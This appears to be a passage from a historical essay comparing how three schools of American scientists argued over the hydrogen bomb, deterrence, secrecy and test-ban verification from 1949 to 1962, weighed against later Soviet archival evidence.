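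What counts is the size of the force, times the share that survives, times the share that gets through:

200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10

A bigger force can be a weaker deterrent if it is easier to destroy. If the rival had 2,000 bombs crowded onto a few airfields, and a surprise attack destroyed all but ten, only five would get through. A government that wants to deter an attack may therefore do better to hide and scatter its bombs than to build more.

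By the same calculation, the minimum rises as the other side's air defenses improve. If only one bomber in ten got through, the twenty surviving bombs would destroy two cities instead of ten, and the weaker country would want a larger force. Oppenheimer's air defense program would have had this effect on Soviet planners. The calculation also makes the officer he ridiculed look more sensible, because minimum deterrence requires protecting the striking force.

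A small force is less convincing as a deterrent when the country under attack is an ally. At the October 1949 meeting, somebody asked the military witnesses whether the United States would respond to a Soviet invasion of Europe by attacking the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, if that meant Soviet bombs on London. They called it a close question. Such doubts explain much of the school's interest in battlefield weapons and ground troops, which might stop an invasion without a threat to destroy cities.

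### The guess about Soviet conduct

Critics said that the GAC was staking the country's safety on Soviet restraint. Over lunch during the October meeting, Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if, and only if, the United States did. He had no good evidence for this. Dean objected that a public renunciation would hand Moscow "a potential monopoly", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called intolerable. Teller thought such a monopoly would make the United States' position hopeless. The majority annex had also called it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion fuel in August 1953, less than four years later.

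The school argued that it could risk guessing wrong because the United States already had atomic bombs. In a letter to Lilienthal in December 1949, DuBridge calculated that a super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy only about 100 times the area, because area grows as the two-thirds power of energy. For any realistic target, thirty atomic bombs would probably do as well. Each super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise yield eight atomic bombs. Allowing for further costs, he put the super's advantage at a factor of two or three for the same area destroyed, a real saving but hardly enough to decide a war. The commissioners, including the two who favored the super, accepted a similar estimate for the years to 1956.

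Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, used the same comparison to challenge the annexes. He asked Truman what the moral difference was if 143 fission bombs could scorch the same 1,000 square miles as one super. This was a strong reply, because the closer the two arsenals were to equal, the safer it was to do without the super, but the harder it was to call the super uniquely evil. DuBridge partly answered this objection when he wrote that he did not need to claim that atomic bombs were moral, only that a great step toward weapons of terror would make the country's position worse.

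Smyth also thought the risk acceptable because a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, so the president could review it early if new negotiations failed. But the commissioners agreed that the bomb would take at least three years to develop, and that keeping level with a determined Soviet effort would require vigorous action at once. If the United States waited and the first warning was a Soviet test, it might spend several years with only atomic bombs.

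Whether those bombs would have been enough depended on how many survived a surprise attack, which neither annex discussed. A hydrogen bomb could miss an airfield by miles and still destroy the bombers on it, so a Soviet monopoly would have threatened the force that was supposed to keep the United States safe if the guess was wrong. The United States could have reduced the danger by dispersing its bombers and protecting their bases, but DuBridge's comparison left out the cost of doing so.

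## The military-superiority school: development without a fixed limit

The scientists who wanted the hydrogen bomb in 1949 would not rely on Soviet restraint to keep the United States safe. Teller was the best known of them. At Berkeley, Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who directed the Radiation Laboratory, supported him, as did Alvarez and the chemist Wendell Latimer. They argued, Teller most fully, that nobody could halt weapons science, that a closed state could cheat on an agreement, and that the arms race would last as long as the political conflict that caused it. They concluded that the United States had to stay ahead until Soviet society opened up enough for outsiders to see what the Soviets were building.

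### A weapon nobody could prevent

In September 1945 a panel of four physicists, including Lawrence, advised the government against developing the hydrogen bomb. Arthur Compton, another member, explained that they "should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the disaster it would cause. Teller disagreed in a letter to Fermi that October, which Galison and Bernstein quote. He called the moral objection "a fallacy" and wrote that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that Americans could only delay it by some years. He thought the United States could build one in five years, and that other countries could plan their research to get the atomic and hydrogen bombs at nearly the same time.

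Teller also expected the research to help international control, since governments would make a sounder agreement if they knew how destructive the weapons could become. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, compared the research to the study of cancer, which nobody wants but everybody needs to understand. The comparison is poor because cancer exists whether or not anyone studies it. Teller's argument depended only on a second country being able to build the bomb, and he was right that there would be one. But he conceded that a delay was possible, and a delay had some value, as the Franck committee had argued.

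### The fear of October 1949

Compton had come to support the hydrogen bomb by 1947 or 1948. Lawrence did so after the Soviet atomic test, and on October 10, 1949, he and Alvarez told Senator McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They reasoned that the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza was a leading authority on the light elements, and that a country unable to match American output of atomic bombs had every incentive to go straight to something bigger. They said they were afraid, for the first time, that the United States might lose a war.

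None of this was evidence of a Soviet program. Three days later, John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, gave a more careful reason for haste, although he went on to oppose the bomb. The laboratory had assumed that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb until 1952. Manley said Americans knew so little about Soviet work that they should stop assuming any timetable for it.

The same day, Teller wrote to his Los Alamos colleagues that the country had to develop the hydrogen bomb as soon as possible, or else establish with reasonable confidence that it would not work. If the Americans lost the race, he wrote, it would hardly matter whether the cause was Soviet brilliance or their own "exaggerated caution and thoroughness". Alvarez gave much the same reason at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954. According to Time, he had feared that Americans would wake up one day to pictures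 of a huge explosion off the coast of Siberia. Harold Urey, the chemist who discovered deuterium, predicted publicly that if only the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, it would tell the United States to surrender.

The school's best argument was that the Americans risked far more by not building the bomb than by building it. If they built it and the Soviet Union did not, they would have used up money, reactor time and some goodwill, but if only the Soviet Union built it, the Americans might lose their independence. Bethe, who opposed the program, accepted that this was a good reason to build the bomb.

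It was a better argument for research than for a crash program on the 1949 design, which was in serious trouble by mid-1950. Stanislaw Ulam's calculations showed how hard the fuel would be to ignite, and he recalled that the bad news once drove Teller to tears. The GAC's technical doubts had been sound. Teller's side could reply that Teller and Ulam found a workable design in 1951 only because they were still looking for one. Gilpin, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists essay, thought scientists in all the schools knew that "technical breakthroughs rarely come unless one is looking for them".

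In March 1950 Teller published an appeal to physicists titled "Back to the Laboratories". He wrote that scientists should find out how the laws of nature work and how those laws can serve human purposes, while the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Scientists are as entitled to advise a government against building a weapon as they are to advise building it, but Teller did not apply his rule very evenly. He had spent the previous autumn campaigning for the bomb, and in April he complained to McMahon's chief aide that the GAC's attitude was hurting recruitment.

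The opposition does not seem to have delayed the hydrogen bomb much. Strauss told reporters in 1960 that the country had developed it in about three years, which was "certainly par for the course". The historian Cushing Strout quoted the remark in a critical review of Teller's 1962 book, *The Legacy of Hiroshima*.

### A second laboratory

Teller also wanted a new weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos, and the Air Force backed him, but the AEC resisted at first. In the usual account, Teller and the generals overcame Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC. In *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, Hacker (1993) accepts that their pressure mattered, but traces the new laboratory's origin to two earlier projects at Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory. Hacker was Livermore's own historian, though his account of its first years is hardly flattering.

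The first project was a giant particle accelerator. Lawrence proposed using its neutrons, instead of neutrons from reactors, to make tritium for the hydrogen bomb. The prototype was a vacuum chamber sixty feet long and sixty feet across. It was too big for Berkeley, so in 1950 the AEC put it on a disused naval air station at Livermore, forty miles away. The production model would have been a quarter of a mile long. The prototype never ran without trouble. Meanwhile, prospectors found plenty of uranium in the American West, and reactors seemed likely to do the job more cheaply. The AEC ended the program in August 1952 but kept the site.

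The second project supplied the people. In May 1951 Los Alamos exploded a 225-kiloton device in the Pacific to show that a fission bomb could ignite fusion fuel, and a team from Berkeley measured the temperature of the burning gas. Hugh Bradner and Herbert York, who had finished his doctorate only two years earlier, led the team. Oppenheimer and Dean, who had been the main opponents of a second laboratory, both later testified that the combination of a ready site and a group of able young physicists helped change their minds.

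Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, approached Lawrence in December 1951. Lawrence showed Teller around Livermore the following February. Teller had more ambitious plans, but he agreed to leave Chicago and work there. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with York in charge. It had a budget of $600,000 and 123 employees, about fifty of whom were still in Berkeley. Its main job was to help Los Alamos, which built the first hydrogen device.

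Livermore's first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, gave such low yields that some observers called them "fizzles". The laboratory kept growing anyway, and two years after it opened it had well over a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million. Teller's allies now had an institution whose staff would keep proposing new weapons, whatever happened to the weapon that had prompted its founding.

### The case for continued testing

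New designs required tests, and Teller argued that the United States should not give up testing in an essay for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*. He accepted that an arms race had probably led to the First World War, but thought "an uncontrolled race for disarmament" among peaceful countries had caused the Second, and that the 1930s were the closer parallel to his own time.

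Teller granted that outsiders could detect tests in the air and the oceans, down to about one kiloton in the air. Underground tests were much harder to detect, and Latter's cavity method could reduce their seismic signal by a factor of 300. Policing muffled explosions above twenty kilotons would require 600 seismic stations in the Soviet Union alone, far more than the Senate witnesses of 1958 had suggested, and probably many site visits every day. Teller thought detection was practically impossible below twenty kilotons.

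A country could also cheat by testing in space. It could send a bomb about as far from the earth as the sun is, let the measuring instruments drift some ten miles away from it, and secretly test up to 500 kilotons. Governments could have prevented this by inspecting every rocket before launch, but the Soviet Union had refused. Teller wondered why American negotiators paid so little attention to the one loophole that inspectors could easily close.

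Where instruments failed, the United States would have to rely on spies, and its intelligence services had predicted neither the first Soviet atomic test nor the hydrogen bomb test. Relying on spies undercut the main reason for starting arms control with a test ban, which was that instruments alone could verify it. If verification depended on spies anyway, Teller asked, why not start with conventional forces, which are harder to hide? He added that a democracy could not organize secret cheating on a treaty, so an unenforceable ban would bind only one side.

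The essay shows that the Soviet Union could have cheated, but not that it would have thought the gain worth the risk. Teller acknowledged this when he wrote that "the only question is whether they choose to do so". He also complained that there was no objective evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped testing, but by his own account such evidence could not exist. His figures assumed that a country could dig huge cavities in limestone reasonably quickly, an assumption he mentioned only in a footnote. The 1963 treaty avoided most of these difficulties by leaving underground tests legal, though it banned tests in space.

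Teller disliked the word "test" because he thought it suggested a check on a finished product. He wrote that each explosion was an experiment, and that the results had made the weapons of 1950 obsolete by 1960. In his view, more experiments would produce lighter warheads, which would allow smaller, more mobile missiles that could survive a surprise attack, at a fraction of the current cost. They would also produce cheap battlefield weapons, many of them below one kiloton.

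Livermore was also working on "clean" bombs that would leave less fallout. After a visit there, Senator Henry Jackson spoke of the scientists' hope of making them "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite", according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. With clean bombs in development, the school could answer Pauling's petition by arguing that a ban would stop research that might reduce fallout. Teller also thought the danger from test fallout was exaggerated. Clean bombs would have mattered most in a nuclear war on an ally's territory, which would produce far more fallout than tests did.

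### Deterrence, small wars and shelters

Teller rejected massive retaliation, the official threat to answer even minor aggression with an all-out nuclear attack, as "impractical and immoral", though his critics often called him a bomb-rattler. He thought the United States should use its full striking power only to deter a massive attack on itself. For that it needed a second-strike force, one able to do intolerable damage after absorbing the first blow. A country with such a force would not need "a nervous trigger finger".

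In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, Teller went further and argued against retaliating even when the United States had certain warning that enemy bombs were on the way. Herman Wolk, who cites the passage in his Air & Space Forces Association article, found this more extreme than the views of many people who attacked Teller. The rule would have made a false alarm much less likely to start a war, but it was only safe if enough American weapons could survive the attack.

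This sounds much like minimum deterrence, and the two schools agreed that the striking force had to be protected. They differed over whether a standoff would last. Teller wrote that mutual deterrence would fail because it ignored "the very different aims of the United States and the Soviet Union". If each country could deter only an attack on itself, a country content with its borders would gain peace, but one that wanted to expand could take small countries one at a time. Szilard also expected mutual deterrence to fail, but he wanted disarmament.

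To stop what he called "Russian nibbling", Teller proposed fighting limited wars with small nuclear weapons, which would give a few soldiers the firepower of a large army. Invading troops would have to spread out to avoid presenting a target, and guerrillas could then pick them off. He thought the two sides could keep such a war limited by restricting its aims and area, without agreeing on a maximum bomb size. The Air Force's supporters also had a moral argument. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nature of Nuclear Warfare* called nuclear weapons simply effective and conventional ones outmoded, and said that what mattered morally was whether civilians were attacked.

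Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, gave a good reason to doubt Teller's limits in the same issue of Daedalus. He had recommended a nuclear strategy in 1957, but now gave more weight to conventional forces. After fifteen years, he wrote, the American services still could not agree on what a limited nuclear war was. Each had its own list of essential targets, and they usually settled disputes by letting everyone hit everything. A war fought that way might look no different from an all-out one. Teller's limits would work only if the enemy could recognize them, and it is hard to see how the enemy could do so if the Americans had not agreed on them.

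Teller also wanted shelters. He thought a good program could save the great majority of Americans even in a ferocious attack, and that the country could rebuild its industry in a few years. He thought that spending about $40 billion, a year's military budget, would accomplish much, and that twice that would be satisfactory. The government was spending about a thousandth of its military budget on such measures. According to Kirkus Reviews, the 1962 book also proposed storing obsolete machinery for use after a war.

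Eight scientists, among them Philip Morrison, answered Teller in the Saturday Evening Post in April 1962. They warned that starting a massive shelter program might itself trigger a nuclear war. Shelters, like air defenses, would weaken a rival's small deterrent, and the rival might enlarge its force or attack before the shelters were ready. Teller could reply that deterrence might fail anyway, and shelters would then save millions of people. Both points are sound, and the choice between them depends on how likely one thinks deterrence is to fail.

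### Why the school wanted less secrecy

Members of this school feared Soviet power, yet they wanted to publish more about nuclear weapons. Teller thought secrecy hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. In his view, it had not kept the Soviet Union from building weapons like the most powerful American ones, and perhaps had not even slowed it down. But it had slowed the Americans, because fewer people could contribute and allies had to repeat each other's work. He argued that the main obstacle for most countries was getting plutonium or an equivalent, and that once they had it they soon learned to make a bomb.

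This school held that a country's lead depends on how fast it invents, and that an open country can invent faster. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, Teller hoped that technical superiority, gained partly by reducing secrecy, would protect the free nations while they moved from NATO to an Atlantic Union and eventually to a world government. A reviewer for Physics Today called these ideas "all on the side of the angels" but found no serious discussion of how to carry them out.

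Teller also expected openness to end the arms race. He took the idea from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged governments near the end of the war to abandon secrecy. Teller reasoned that if international law guaranteed the free exchange of information everywhere, a country could hardly develop weapons in secret, and arms control would become manageable. The consultants of 1946 had hoped for the same openness but expected an international authority to bring it about, whereas Teller wanted openness to come before arms control.

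He proposed that the United States give up secrecy about scientific and technical facts in planned stages while pressing all other governments to do the same. He added that it might also spend a billion dollars a year on joint projects such as the study of the oceans and the weather. He expected little from the Soviet government at first, but thought individual Soviet scientists might respond. The Federation of American Scientists essay describes a more cautious position within the school. Many members wanted nuclear secrets declassified only if countries had firmly agreed to prevent military uses, or if the peaceful countries had enough bombs to deter the rest.

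The weak point in Teller's plan was the period when only the United States would be open, because the Soviet Union could read American results and keep its own secret. He could fairly say that the Soviets would discover the basic science anyway. That argument is less convincing for the design of a light warhead, which he thought American scientists would need years of experiments to improve. If the knowledge was worth that much effort, publishing it would have given the Soviet Union a lot.

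### Where "ahead" would stop

John von Neumann, a mathematician who supported the hydrogen bomb, made the bluntest case for unlimited development. Oppenheimer recalled him saying that there was no such thing as saturation and that he did not think "any weapon can be too large". By 1960 Teller was more interested in small weapons, but he did not say when the country would have enough of them. He expected the designs of 1970 to make the current ones obsolete.

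Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the White House, objected to this in his foreword to the Daedalus issue. He had helped build American defenses for about fifteen years and had seen the Soviet Union match each advance. By then, both countries had more destructive weapons and no defense against them. He concluded that each country was "running an arms race with itself".

If the United States keeps a steady three-year lead while the Soviet Union goes from being able to destroy ten American cities to being able to destroy a hundred, Americans are in more danger even though the lead hasn't shrunk. Teller had a partial answer, because some inventions make both sides safer. Either country has less reason to shoot first if its missiles can survive a surprise attack. This is a reason to build such missiles, but it does not show that the United States had to stay ahead. It even suggests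 that Americans would have been safer if the Soviet Union had them too.

The school's main reply was that the Soviet Union would build new weapons whatever the United States did, so restraint would only give away the lead. Wiesner partly supported this when he wrote that neither country would lag for long in any new weapon. If he was right, American restraint would not stop the Soviet Union, but an American lead would not last either. He wanted a negotiated limit on both countries, not unilateral restraint. Teller thought such an agreement was impossible with a closed state. Neither man could see the Soviet records that would show how far Moscow's programs depended on American ones.

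By Teller's account, even a permanent lead would not have ended the race. He wrote that real openness would require the Soviet Union to stop being a police state, and American weapons designers had no control over that. Until then, there would always be a case for the next weapon. Von Hippel (1983) reported that more than twenty years later, Teller was telling Reader's Digest readers that six popular myths were holding back the military response that Soviet aggression required.

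## Where the schools parted, and what the evidence shows

The schools disagreed mainly about four questions: whether Soviet leaders would match American restraint, whether anyone could leave a feasible weapon undeveloped, how much force deters an attack, and whether governments could verify compliance with an agreement. Soviet archives, memoirs and test records have since provided partial answers to all four. Archives can't settle the rest, which depends on what would have happened if Truman had decided differently about the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

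### Would Soviet leaders have held back?

The control school had to believe that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war enough to accept a fair agreement. Finite containment required only some chance that an American example or offer would hold back the Soviet program, and enough atomic bombs to keep the United States safe if it did not. The military-superiority school had to believe that Stalin would build the hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did.

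The dates favor the military-superiority school because they show that Truman's announcement did not give Stalin the idea of a hydrogen bomb. In September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, that fission bombs might fuse light nuclei and release even more energy. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, finds that espionage helped the early theoretical work but that Soviet physicists developed many important ideas independently. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, write that by 1949 Soviet physicists had recorded the two main ideas behind the bomb they tested in 1953. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, notes that both governments started high-priority programs in late 1949 or early 1950.

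Earlier American research may have encouraged the Soviet hydrogen bomb project. In a 1994 essay, the Federation of American Scientists blamed Teller, arguing that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb after hearing of his project. Soviet intelligence had certainly heard of it by 1947, when an agent asked Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, what he knew about "the tritium bomb". The wording made Fuchs suspect that Moscow had other sources. But by 1950 Soviet physicists had ideas of their own, and they would still have had them if the United States had decided to stop.

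Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas lay behind the first Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrentii Beria, the police chief who ran the nuclear project, from going ahead. If the Americans had stopped, he wrote, the two men would have taken it for a trick, or for stupidity or weakness.

Sakharov joined the work in 1948 as a young physicist and had no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed guess. He is a better witness to the mood among the scientists, who "never questioned the vital importance of the work". They worked behind barbed wire, with high salaries and a labor camp nearby. Peter Kapitsa, the one leading Soviet physicist who got out of the atomic project, told York that his reasons had been neither moral nor political, and that he had known his country would have to have the bomb too.

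The historian David Holloway based *Stalin and the Bomb* on interviews with Soviet participants and newly opened archives. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he explained that he began the book sympathetic to Niels Bohr's hope that an early approach to Stalin could have led to cooperation, but no longer held that hope when he finished. He thought Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He also described how Beria received an authentic British report in 1941 showing that an atomic bomb was possible, but suspected a trap because the intelligence seemed too good. Given that suspicion, Beria would probably have distrusted a public promise too.

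Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that the American bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, for fear of inviting more pressure. This is good evidence of how he responded to threats, but weaker evidence of how he would have responded to an offer to give something up, because he never received one.

A year after Stalin died in March 1953, the Soviet premier, Georgii Malenkov, warned that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization". Khrushchev attacked him for it, but in 1956 Khrushchev himself declared that war was no longer inevitable. From 1958 to 1961, each side matched the other's restraint by suspending nuclear tests. The finite containment scientists were probably wrong about the Soviet government in 1949, but their hopes for mutual restraint were more realistic under Stalin's successors.

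### Could anyone leave a feasible weapon undeveloped?

The control school thought restraint was possible only if an international body held the dangerous materials everywhere. The finite containment school thought one country could hold back on its own, or at least wait while it sought an agreement. Teller and his allies thought Americans could delay the hydrogen bomb but not prevent it.

In 1949 nobody knew that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and the existing design would not have worked. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's decision, Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett found that the design would need "spectacular" quantities of tritium. The neutrons used to make one kilogram of tritium in a reactor could instead have made about seventy kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.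 Fermi and Ulam then calculated that the fuel would probably not keep burning even if ignited, because heat would escape faster than the reactions produced it.

Bethe thought these calculations could have come earlier, since the data were available. If the AEC had ordered them first, Truman would have had to decide on a bomb that did not work. The results "would have led nearly every scientist to give up", Bethe wrote. The program survived because scientists discovered in 1951 that radiation from a fission bomb could compress the fusion fuel in a separate second stage. In Bethe's account this "came about by a series of accidents", one of them the choice of mechanism for a test that year called George.

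If Bethe was right, an American decision to wait might have delayed the weapon for a long time. But the Soviet Union reached the same principle by another route. Its first thermonuclear bomb, the Sloika or "layer cake", had a uranium core surrounded by layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Chemical explosives compressed the core and layers, but were too weak to do it well. In January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich proposed compressing the fuel with an atomic bomb instead, and their sketch shows what looks like a Sloika as the second stage. Wellerstein and Geist infer that the Sloika led to the two-stage design.

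Hirsch and Mathews had suspected another source, the fallout from the first large American test, which carried traces of the compression. Bethe thought a competent group could have interpreted those traces. The Soviet documents do not support this explanation. After their own success, Soviet scientists were still unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle, which would be odd if they had learned it from American debris. Espionage did not give them a shortcut either. Fuchs had passed on a design that used radiation to compress part of the fuel, but Soviet physicists preferred a simpler arrangement, according to Physics Today (1996).

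Two countries separately arrived at the same invention, which is fairly strong evidence that someone would eventually have built the weapon, but does not show when.

| Date | Test | Yield | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | First two-stage device; about 80 tons, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb without fusion fuel |
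| August 12, 1953 | Sloika (USSR) | 400 kilotons | Single-stage bomb, about a fifth of its energy from fusion; an aircraft could drop it |
| March 1, 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Two-stage device with solid fuel, easily adapted for aircraft |
| November 22, 1955 | RDS-37 (USSR) | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet two-stage bomb, set to about half its full power |

The Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States if the Sloika counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts the gap at three years, by comparing Mike with the first Soviet test of a similar design. People who thought the United States had lost its lead because of Oppenheimer preferred the nine-month figure. Three years is the right figure for the technology, but the Sloika was about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and for some months it was the only deliverable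 thermonuclear bomb either country had tested.

### What a delay would have cost

In his book *The Advisors* and the 1975 article, Herbert York, Livermore's first director, used these dates to work out what the GAC's advice would have risked. He assumed that the United States gave up the super but improved its fission bombs, and that the Soviet Union did not follow its example. The Sloika test of August 1953 would then have prompted an American crash program. The program would have had wide political support, much better computers than in 1950 and some experimental data on fusion. York estimated that it would have produced a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

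In what York called the "worst plausible" world, the Soviet two-stage test still took place in November 1955. The United States would then have been between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought a gap of a few months would have meant little, because a country typically needs years to turn a prototype into a large force, and American factories could produce more. In his "most probable" world, the Soviet test slipped to 1957 or 1958 because Soviet designers had not learned from Mike that a better bomb was possible. The Americans kept a substantial lead in that world.

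The Soviet documents make York's worst case more likely than he thought, since they suggest that Soviet designers could find the two-stage principle without American help. The designers also had an enlarged Sloika ready to test by August 1955, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. By DuBridge's rule relating area to energy, it would have destroyed a little over twice the area that King, the largest American fission bomb, would have. The United States would have been at a disadvantage, but far from helpless.

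York's timetable for the American program is less certain. He assumed that somebody would have the same idea about as quickly the second time. But the George test, which Bethe counted among the lucky accidents, was part of the program the GAC opposed and might not have happened without that program. An American restart in 1953 might have taken much longer than York thought. The Soviet program might also have taken much longer without Mike, if Mike's success encouraged it more than the documents show.

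A rough formula helps to separate the disagreements. Let *p* be the chance that the Soviet Union would also have held back, *G* the gain if it did, and *L* the loss if it did not. Restraint was worth trying if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *p* was one in twenty, the gain had to be more than nineteen times the loss. Sakharov and Holloway give reasons to think *p* was small while Stalin lived. York could accept that because he argued that *L* was small too. He thought restraint might, at best, have delayed the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms limitation more seriously, could deal with it. He gave this much less than an even chance but thought it worth a small risk. For Strauss, *L* was enormous because he believed a Soviet lead might have ended the country's independence.

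How long a Soviet lead would have lasted and how many bombers would have survived an attack are questions of fact. People who agreed on both could still disagree about whether a few dangerous months were worse than a permanent competition in hydrogen bombs.

### The offer nobody made

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman faced the wrong choice. He found York's case "persuasive technically, but not politically", because he believed no president could have renounced the bomb unilaterally and then survived politically if the Soviets appeared to make a breakthrough. Bundy thought Truman decided correctly on the evidence he had.

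The United States could have offered the Soviet Union a ban on thermonuclear tests. Bundy developed this idea from the pledge in Fermi and Rabi's minority annex. Like the pledge, a ban would have needed no inspectors, and it would have allowed theoretical research to continue. It had to come before the first test, because afterwards at least one country would know how to build a thermonuclear bomb.

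Nobody put Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Truman. The committee respected the secrecy rules and left the lobbying to the other side, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it. Oppenheimer understood the proposal, but he warned George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, that any plan less binding than the official one of 1946 would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. Kennan did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test while a ban was still possible, but by then the program had too much momentum.

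Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted the ban, and Stalin had a reason to refuse it. Both countries could have kept building atomic bombs, but the United States had hundreds and the Soviet Union had a handful, and the ban would have denied Stalin a weapon that might have offset the American lead. The 1946 plan had failed partly over the same kind of advantage. The two governments would also have had to agree on what counted as a thermonuclear test, and the GAC itself wanted to test boosted fission bombs, which burn a little fusion fuel.

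Still, an offer would have given up far less than a unilateral renunciation. If Stalin had refused within a few months, the Americans could have gone ahead, and the calculations that ruled out the original design could have continued in the meantime. Bundy argues convincingly that the government should have studied the idea. Historians can't tell from the archives whether it would have prevented anything, because Soviet officials never had to answer such a proposal.

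### How much force deters?

The control school thought that no quantity of weapons could keep the peace for long. The finite-containment school relied on minimum deterrence. The military-superiority school accepted the need for a protected striking force, but thought the country also had to keep improving its weapons and be able to stop smaller acts of aggression.

This disagreement came partly from different ideas of what the weapons were for. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A planner who had to win a war could conclude that the United States needed far more bombs, while someone who wanted only to deter Stalin from starting one could conclude that bombs for seventy cities were enough.

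Holloway cites figures showing that the American stockpile grew from 369 weapons in 1950 to over 27,000 in 1962, when the Soviet stockpile was about 3,300. The United States also had bases close to Soviet territory and many more bombers that could reach the other side. The smaller Soviet force was still enough to frighten American leaders. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower told Soviet leaders that a country using modern weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". Khrushchev recalled that he went home encouraged because his enemies "probably feared us as much as we feared them".

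Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear powers all thought nuclear war unacceptable, and each knew that the others thought so. Military planners on both sides still aimed to win a war and prepared to strike first if they saw an attack coming, but neither side expected to escape retaliation, even after a successful first strike. This is close to what the finite containment school had predicted.

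American nuclear superiority did not stop lesser Soviet challenges. On January 30, 1950, the day before Truman's announcement, Stalin told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that he was now willing to help with an attack on the South. The Soviet Union then had only a few atomic bombs. Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more to Stalin than the nuclear balance. Khrushchev threatened the Western position in Berlin in 1958 and again in 1961, and the United States was far ahead both times.

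Teller could answer that Khrushchev backed down over Berlin both times, and that a weaker United States might have had to give way. The record is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that neither government wanted a nuclear war over the city. One of Khrushchev's colleagues, who prepared charges for his removal in October 1964, wrote that no Soviet leaders were "such fools as think it necessary to fight" for a free city of Berlin.

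American superiority also helped to bring on the most dangerous crisis of the period, although it was supposed to discourage Soviet risk-taking. Holloway judges that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to defend the island but mainly to improve a poor strategic position. The United States had 203 intercontinental missiles that year and the Soviet Union had 36.

None of this shows how small a force would have been enough to prevent war. Nobody can tell whether 2,000 American weapons would have kept the peace as well as 27,000 did, because the war they were meant to prevent never happened.

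### Could governments check an agreement?

The 1946 plan assumed inspectors could not catch a determined cheat unless an international authority also owned the dangerous plants. By the late 1950s, scientists of the finite containment school thought a test ban needed only enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk. Teller thought a closed state could always hide something, and that what it hid might be decisive.

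Fermi and Rabi were right that tests in the atmosphere could be detected. The United States had detected the first Soviet atomic explosion, in August 1949, after an urgent effort that Lewis Strauss had started, as Holloway (1996) recounts. Strauss, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, had thus helped provide a way to check a ban on it. In September 1953 a panel that included Bethe and Fermi analyzed fallout from the Sloika. The panel established that fusion had contributed substantially to the explosion, estimated how much uranium the bomb contained and concluded that it was not a two-stage design.

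The drawback was that the first certain sign of a violation might come only when the violator tested a working design. The other country would then need two or three years to catch up, and York and Strauss disagreed about whether it could safely remain behind for that long.

Underground tests were harder to detect. In their dispute over muffled explosions, Bethe and Teller agreed on the physics but not on the risk. Bethe, unlike Teller, thought a treaty's political benefits outweighed the danger of cheating. According to the Air & Space Forces Association article, the eight scientists who answered Teller in 1962 complained that too much of the debate concerned what was possible instead of what was probable. That describes the difference fairly but does not refute Teller, because a country may sensibly guard against an unlikely event if the damage would be great enough. The two men disagreed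 about how much damage a few hidden tests could do.

Later evidence weakened Teller's broader claim that outsiders could not see what a closed state was building. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no sign of a fast-growing force, and by the summer of 1961 satellite pictures had made it clear that the United States was ahead, even though Soviet society had not opened up. Analysts could use the pictures to count missiles, but not to detect small explosions in caves. Bundy thought in 1982 that a ban on all tests would still require inspections on the ground, a principle the Soviet Union had accepted by then.

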